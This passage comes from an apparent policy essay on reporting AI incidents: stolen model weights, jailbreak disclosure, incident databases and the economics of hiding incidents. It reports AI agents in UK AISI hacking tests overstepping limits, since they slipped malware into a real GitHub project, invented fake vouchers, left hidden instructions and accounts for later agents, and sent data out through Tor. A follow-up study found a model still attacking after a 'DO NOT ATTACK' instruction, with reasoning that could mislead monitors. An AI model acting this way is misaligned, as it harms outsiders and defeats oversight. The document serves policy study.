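For model weights, a regulator could borrow more from the vetting of pathogen researchers than from the counting of vials. It could require developers to record everyone who can open the weight files and every authorised copy, including those at cloud providers. A developer that put a different watermark in each copy might then be able to identify which one had leaked, as Mistral did. These measures would not reveal a theft by themselves, but they would help trace its source.

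The reporting trigger matters more. Laboratories have to report a release even if nobody falls ill, whereas the American state AI laws require developers to report stolen weights only if someone is hurt. If the pathogen rules had used that condition in 2024, the programme would have received none of the 273 release reports or nine loss reports, and inspectors would have lost their best information on which laboratories had repeated accidents.

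Wei and Heim describe a similar gap in data-breach laws, based on work by Kesari. Some American states exempted encrypted data from the duty to report, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap then had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The study shows that companies read such conditions closely and use them, but it does not prove that a stricter rule for model weights would prevent thefts.

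A developer cannot fix a stolen copy of a model on a thief's computer, so it could not justify keeping the theft secret until a fix was ready. It might reasonably ask for a few days of secrecy while investigators trace the copy. Early warning would still help others. If the stolen model were good at finding software flaws, for example, companies could fix their own software sooner. The warning could go first to governments and the makers of important software, much as governments receive alerts from the nuclear database before the public does.

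#### Hosted models

A hosted model can sometimes be repaired faster than ordinary software, because the provider can change it for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install an update. But the repair may be incomplete. Wei and Heim note that security flaws can be patched, while failures in AI behaviour are probabilistic and harder to remove. If a new filter cut the success rate of a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, from 20% to 1%, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An entry that marked the jailbreak as fixed would therefore be misleading.

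A public list of jailbreaks in use would also help attackers, since a method that works on one model may work on another. CISA's list avoids much of this problem because it includes only flaws that attackers already know about and that have a remedy. AI companies could share jailbreaks privately until they had tested their defences, then publish a description without the working prompt.

Shared identifiers would be useful straight away. Anthropic and Microsoft use different names for what may be the same Russian espionage group, and a reseller platform that uses three companies' models may appear in their records under three names. A shared identifier would let the companies combine what they know, though each would first need to be confident it was looking at the same operator.

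Common numbers could also help to estimate how many operators nobody has found. Suppose AI developers report 100 reseller platforms, cloud providers report 60, and 30 platforms appear on both lists under the same number. The developers have found half of the cloud providers' 60, so they may have found about half of all platforms, which would make the total about 200. Together the two groups have found 130, leaving roughly 70 unknown. This assumes that each group finds platforms independently. If both tend to notice the largest ones, the true total is higher.

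The IAEA's category for incidents of undetermined intent would also suit AI misuse, including the chikungunya case. If developers had to choose between "malicious" and "innocent", they would probably overstate their confidence.

Evidence about hosted models is spread among developers, cloud providers, resellers and victims, so a single source of reports would miss much of it. Wei and Heim cite the FAA's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which include an estimated 91% of such collisions. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff add details to existing reports.

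#### Would AI staff report their own mistakes?

Several proposals for AI would copy aviation's voluntary reporting system. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a national hub run by NIST, partly because NIST, like NASA, does not punish the people who report to it. The paper also proposed giving contributors earlier or fuller access to the data, similar to the reward the nuclear database offers governments.

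Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI could go the same way:

- AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data.
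- Harm from general-purpose AI occurs in many industries, so a reporting system would have to deal with far more kinds of people than pilots and air traffic staff.
- Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.
- The close relationship between the FAA and airlines could, in AI, let companies gain too much influence over their regulator.

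The comparison with rail is strong evidence that NASA's involvement is not enough by itself. The argument about competition is weaker for some incidents, because AI companies already share some findings about reseller platforms and unauthorised access. They may cooperate against an outsider who threatens all of them and still hide their own mistakes. The lack of unions matters less for ASRS, because pilots report to NASA directly.

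The FAA can reward a pilot for reporting by not suspending his licence. No agency licenses AI engineers, so a promise not to punish them would give them little reason to report. They have more reason to fear losing their jobs or their shares in the company. A voluntary system for AI would therefore have to protect engineers from their employers, and NASA's practice of removing names might not be enough. The details of an incident could identify the company, as with California's anonymised summaries, and its managers could probably guess which of a few dozen people had written the report.

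The engineers' reports could still be valuable. If any of the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June against stopping the ExploitGym test had second thoughts, a confidential channel would have let them raise the alarm outside the company two weeks before the attack. But someone with the authority to phone OpenAI would have had to read the report quickly. NASA can pass an urgent warning to the FAA, which has the power to act on it, but no American agency has comparable power over AI tests.

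#### An outside investigator

Wei and Heim see the NTSB's independence as a reason companies take part in its investigations, since they gain access to information about what went wrong. For a serious incident involving a hosted model, the board could be a better example to follow than ASRS, because it does not need someone to volunteer a report and much of the evidence would be in one company's transcripts.

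The NTSB decides for itself what to examine and publish, while the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had to accept OpenAI's terms on both. The NTSB has also investigated many accidents, so it can compare maintenance across airlines, whereas a team invited by one company sees only what happened there.

An AI investigation board would need legal power to demand logs and to order companies to preserve them. It would also need staff who understood the models, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the companies it would investigate. The NTSB deals with the same problem by letting manufacturers' engineers take part in investigations under its rules. In a misuse case, an AI board would have to be more careful than the NTSB about whom it invited and what it published. Reports on airline mistakes rarely help anyone cause harm, but an account of how a criminal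 got past a safeguard could help another criminal do the same.

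## What should be made public, and by whom

An investigation board could explain a few serious incidents in depth, but somebody would still have to record the rest. Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents from companies, researchers or the press. Most aim to record harm that AI systems cause, so stolen weights and smuggled servers don't fit their definitions well.

### Existing databases and exchanges

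Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. By mid-November 2026, the database's entries were numbered up to 1,828.

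Because near harm counts, the database's editors could include a theft of weights that hurt nobody, if someone had made it public. They would have little reason to include the smuggling of a server to China, because that need not involve an AI system doing anything. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups, none of them for stolen weights or diverted hardware.

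Banned accounts appear only indirectly. One entry covers the Chinese influence campaigns that OpenAI described in June, and another covers Google's allegation that scammers used Gemini to build phishing sites. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in a year would not have individual entries, and a ban that the provider did not disclose would not appear at all.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed about 19,000 events in November, all taken from news articles, which the OECD says do not represent its official views. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, which can include a breach of intellectual property rights. Stealing weights breaches those rights, but the harm is caused by the thief rather than the model. The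 monitor also lists hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm, so a theft reported in the news might still qualify as a hazard.

The OECD's incident-reporting framework, intended as a benchmark for all countries, uses the same definition, so a government that copied it would have the same gap. AIAAIC, a smaller repository, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes any theft that the owner keeps secret.

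MITRE runs a more private exchange, which shares reports with other organisations but does not publish them or accept anonymous ones. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and MITRE's form was the longest, with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. A developer whose model weights were stolen could use the form to describe how the intruder got in.

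The Future of Life Institute found that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information on unauthorised access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the forum's agreement also covers jailbreaks, and they ask the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

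| Body | Stolen weights | Diverted server | Banned account | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Possibly, as a near harm, once public | Unlikely | The misuse, if the provider or a court reveals it | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Possibly, as a hazard, if the press reports it | Unlikely | The misuse, if the press reports it | Everyone |
| MITRE's exchange | Yes, if the owner submits it | Unlikely | Only if the account was used to attack an AI system | Organisations with which MITRE shares reports |
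| Frontier Model Forum | Probably, if the owner is a member | Unlikely | Possibly, as a warning to other members | Members |

These answers are interpretations of the definitions, and editors could decide otherwise. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety reporting, which concerns people whom an AI system may harm, from security reporting, which concerns attacks on the system itself. This distinction helps explain the gaps, because the two public databases mainly do safety reporting. The public record of diverted servers still consists mostly of indictments and journalism.

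### The argument for publication

The case for publishing more rests on three premises:

1. People can defend themselves against a threat only if they know about it.
2. Companies report too little when nobody outside can check what they left out.
3. Governments need to know how common incidents are, as well as what the worst ones looked like.

If all three premises are true, someone should publish accounts of individual incidents as well as totals. But each premise supports a different kind of disclosure, and each has its own objections.

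#### Warning people at risk

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains a good example of a warning that worked. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing models on hacking exercises and had given them internet access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and invented people to vouch for it. A student in Texas warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and the maintainer rejected the code.

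Only the people at risk needed the warning. AISI told GitHub before it published anything and worked with the company to alert the users whom the model had contacted. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed the same order for dangerous abilities found in models, which is to tell those who can act, then give them as much time as possible before the public hears. The need to warn people at risk therefore supports prompt private warnings, and publication only where nobody can list those people. Publication may be needed after the theft of a model that can find software flaws, because every company that uses computers might be at risk.

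One objection is that attackers can learn from published reports what a company can detect. AISI disclosed that traffic through Tor, a network that hides where users connect from, had set off its alarm, so a future intruder may avoid Tor. However, a banned user already knows that the provider noticed. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days, before Anthropic had published anything about it. Other offenders can still learn from publication, but a company can limit what they learn by naming malicious websites and files while keeping its detection thresholds secret.

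Published reports can also spread dangerous methods, including jailbreaks, though the risk varies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Withholding one method protects little when a hundred others are available. It may protect much more for a technique that strengthens a virus, because few people could work that out alone. This makes Anthropic's decision to withhold most detail from its biology cases easier to defend than a blanket rule of silence.

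#### Checking the companies

Barton-Cooper offers his own experience as evidence that companies ignore unwelcome reports. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An understaffed team could explain the silence, but he and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a company may be safer in court if it never acknowledges the report.

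*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a duty to disclose safety test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Reports from outsiders reduce what a company gains by not looking for problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. However, although customers can notice that a service has failed, outsiders are unlikely to notice that someone has copied a model's weights.

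Those accused in a public report may have no way to respond. Incident 1587 in the AI Incident Database concerns a threat report that the security firm Koi Security produced with AI help, which allegedly led others to block the web domains of the company MeetingTV. Threat reports by AI developers could do similar damage to a reseller or a laboratory, and one that is not publicly named cannot defend itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, was more careful when agents from another firm's safety tests tried to break into its website in October 2026. It did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified them.

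A developer that accuses someone can ask for a reply before publishing, unless the warning would help the accused destroy evidence. It can also publish the reply and prominently correct its own errors. A developer that cannot safely do any of this could describe the method the accused used without naming them.

Companies and public bodies can also use incident reports to promote themselves. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists an earlier headline that asked whether Anthropic's three break-ins were a real worry or marketing. An announcement that a model has hacked three companies does advertise the model's skill. AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" in the report on its own failure. A rule on what reports must contain would help more than a rule against boasting. A company will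 find it harder to turn a report into an advertisement if it must state when it first saw a warning, who dismissed it and how many innocent accounts it suspended.

#### Counting

Public databases cannot yet provide reliable counts of harmful incidents. Atherton says that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search back through the local press. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from that summer concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

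Growth in incident counts is just as hard to interpret. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 counted 108 new entries, and the summer's 148 was 37% higher, but some of the new entries describe events from years earlier. The OECD's monitor depends on what journalists choose to cover. According to its page, AI incidents have lately attracted more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

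Counting incidents also requires agreement on what one incident is, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. For example, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 test runs, which a database could reasonably enter as one, 10 or 19 incidents. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort, while Constellation Research describes them as 19 attacks.

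This objection is a reason to be cautious with existing totals and to publish better ones. If AISI had published only its worst run, readers could not have told whether it was one run in 10 or one in 10,000.

### What silence is worth

Whether companies will report incidents depends partly on what a report costs them. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. If a firm hides a reportable incident and has a 10% chance of exposure, that penalty costs it $100,000 on average (0.1 × $1 million). The firm can save money by staying silent if reporting would cost more than $100,000 in legal work, claims and lost customers.

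The full calculation is slightly less favourable to silence, because customers would also leave if someone else revealed the incident. If the firm loses $2 million whenever the incident becomes public, reporting costs it $2 million, while silence costs 0.1 × ($2 million + $1 million), or $300,000. All the table's figures are invented, and each row changes only one thing.

| Change | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
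|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3 million | $2 million | Silence |
| Immunity removes $0.5 million of legal claims after a report | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Audits raise the chance of exposure to 70% | $2.1 million | $2 million | Reporting |
| A firm caught hiding an incident loses a further $20 million in contracts | $2.3 million | $2 million | Reporting |
| The penalty is $600 million | $60.2 million | $2 million | Reporting |
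| The report is confidential, with a 5% chance of a leak and $50,000 of legal work | $0.3 million | $0.15 million | Reporting |

Immunity does little here because most of the loss comes from customers leaving, which no law can prevent. Confidentiality works with a low penalty because it directly reduces that loss. This is a good reason to let companies report privately to an agency first, even if the agency later publishes totals. The $600 million row shows the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and a fine that large makes the chance of exposure almost irrelevant.

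Kolt and colleagues proposed something close to the fourth row. Developers would pay a bond when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. In this example, a bond of $17 million would make the two costs equal. A company that expected to have something to hide could decline to join, so the bond works best if customers or governments require it.

Employees who might reveal an incident also raise the expected cost of silence. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The expected cost of silence is then about $1.2 million, still less than the cost of reporting. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 3%, the chance of exposure would rise to 78% and the expected cost of silence to $2.3 million.

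A firm that has not yet looked for incidents must first decide whether to search its old transcripts. If a search costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding an incident that the firm must make public, at a cost of $2 million, searching costs $700,000 on average. If the firm does not search, it has nothing to report and risks no penalty. An outsider has a 10% chance of finding any incident there is, so not searching costs $60,000 on average (0.3 × 0.1 × $2 million). Even with confidential reporting, searching would cost $145,000. Firms have other reasons to search, such as stopping an attack before it gets worse, but on these figures only a duty to search, or an auditor who searches for them, removes the financial advantage of not searching.

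### Designs that answer the objections

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments, other developers and chosen outside experts see reports of incidents and the safeguards against them, but that only governments see how a company trains its models. An incident report would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's design and training data. Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own, a rule similar to the one that encourages countries to join the nuclear trafficking database.

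The proposal, some of whose contributors worked at Google DeepMind, called for full reports of unauthorised access to weights and of leaks by insiders, even if nobody was hurt. It would therefore have covered more thefts than the state laws that followed. It would also have revealed a company's security failures to its competitors, which is a lot to ask of companies in a voluntary scheme.

A company can publish in stages as it learns more. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face issued a short statement on 16 July 2026 and, 11 days later, a technical account that gave times to the minute and quoted the intruder's commands. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report of 26 August repeated much of a talk its researchers had given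 earlier that month at Black Hat, a security conference. People at the conference therefore heard much of the explanation weeks before the public could read it.

Any delay in disclosure needs an end date that the company does not control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that security researchers used to accept embargoes of a few months, but that Anthropic and OpenAI now require non-disclosure agreements with no time limit in the programmes that pay for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so the two have a professional interest in freer rules, but the wording of the agreements supports their complaint.

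Names can be hard to remove when part of an incident took place in public. AISI did not name the student or the project he helped to protect, and its technical report used labels such as "PERSON_C" (extracts in Willison, 2026). Reuters identified both anyway. The exchange had happened on a public GitHub page, so anyone who knew roughly what to look for could search for it. Kolt and colleagues would remove developers' names from the versions of reports given to competitors and outside experts, but not from the government's. They warned that readers might still identify some developers.

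O'Brien and colleagues suggested a clearinghouse inside the US government that would receive reports about dangerous AI abilities, sort them and pass them to the agencies able to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do this for jailbreaks. It would grade each one on a common scale, warn all the affected developers at once, set an embargo and later publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Developers now grade jailbreaks themselves, often by secret criteria, and have an incentive to call them minor.

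Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that lets a researcher fill in one form, with six compulsory fields, and send it to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. Of the 12 existing systems the team surveyed, only three allowed anonymous reports. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including the companies that would receive the reports, but the tool cannot make those companies respond.

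Any clearinghouse would also be a target. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could strike the reporting system. A competitor might file false reports, and anyone who broke in would find a list of working jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage from a break-in by deleting prompts once developers had fixed the problem, or by storing only a description of each prompt and leaving the prompt with the person who found it.

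**Protection for people who report in good faith.** Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the provider's terms, and some findings are dangerous to possess. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might face prosecution. The law may also punish possession of child abuse images whatever the reason, yet only one of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave people making reports guidance on such images. Kolt and colleagues proposed *safe harbours*, legal provisions that would shield companies from liability arising from a report.

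A safe harbour should protect a developer from liability for reporting an incident, but not for the incident itself. Otherwise a developer could leave its weights on an open server, report the theft and escape claims from anyone the thief later harmed.

### AISI's report as a model

AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August 2026, a week after discovering it. The account covers far more than the date, reason and short description that California requires of developers.

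| Element | What AISI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Detection | On 28 July security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor. The behaviour had begun on 25 July |
| Containment | Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour |
| Scale | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models |
| Methods | Fake identities, harmful files, hidden instructions for other AI tools, and accounts left for later agents to reuse |
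| Effects | No evidence of real harm, though some actions had limited effects |
| Causes | Open internet access, hard and sometimes misconfigured tasks, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| Its own errors | It had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live |
| Notification | GitHub before publication, and other affected parties |
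| Uncertainty | Whether the model knew that its targets were real |
| Changes | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution |

The number of runs is especially useful because it lets readers calculate rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates apply only to one pair of exercises, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found accounts that earlier agents had left for them.

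AISI was fairly hard on itself, but Willison still found its setup more surprising than the models' behaviour, because he thought agents with open internet access and no cyber filters were bound to attack real targets. AISI calls that configuration common practice, which may be true but is also a convenient defence. AISI could not determine what Mythos 5 had understood, and said so in its report instead of delaying publication until it could.

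In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (November 2026) put the model back into simulated versions of the incident. They edited the summary it used to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every sample. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

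The researchers conclude that the model was probably reasoning its way to a convenient answer, though a simulation cannot fully reproduce the original run. They also warn that such reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. This finding is valuable to every developer, and the researchers needed the complete transcript to reach it. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each would see the complete transcript and a larger group would see a version with sensitive details removed. Anthropic published a separate analysis, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

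AISI sells no product, so it had less to lose than a company would, although it relies on developers for access to their models. It was also investigating its own conduct. METR's review will add the most if METR, unlike the investigators at OpenAI, can choose which days and decisions to examine.

In a report on a compromised commercial agent, Pustozerova and colleagues would also include the agent's permissions, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to memory, and its messages to other agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for some AI systems for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short when an attacker plants false memories gradually and the harm appears much later.

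### Dividing the work

The operator usually has the best evidence and should publish the first account, but it should not be the only one to decide what happened or whether to tell the public. If model weights are stolen, a government agency could set a short, fixed delay before publication to allow time for private warnings and for tracing the copy. The public account would then identify the model, give the dates of the theft and its discovery, and list any safety filters missing from the copy. It could leave out how the thief got in.

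For diverted servers, the Commerce Department could publish quarterly totals, by country, of machines that exporters and data centres report missing. It would not have to name buyers under investigation. Prosecutors would still reveal individual cases when they brought charges, and comparing those cases with the totals would show how many missing machines never led to charges.

For *banned accounts*, developers could publish totals, including how many accounts they restored, alongside the selected cases in their threat reports. Outsiders don't need a list of users. The number restored matters because providers make mistakes. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images in July 2026. A developer that restored no accounts might have banned none by mistake, or it might lack a working appeals process.
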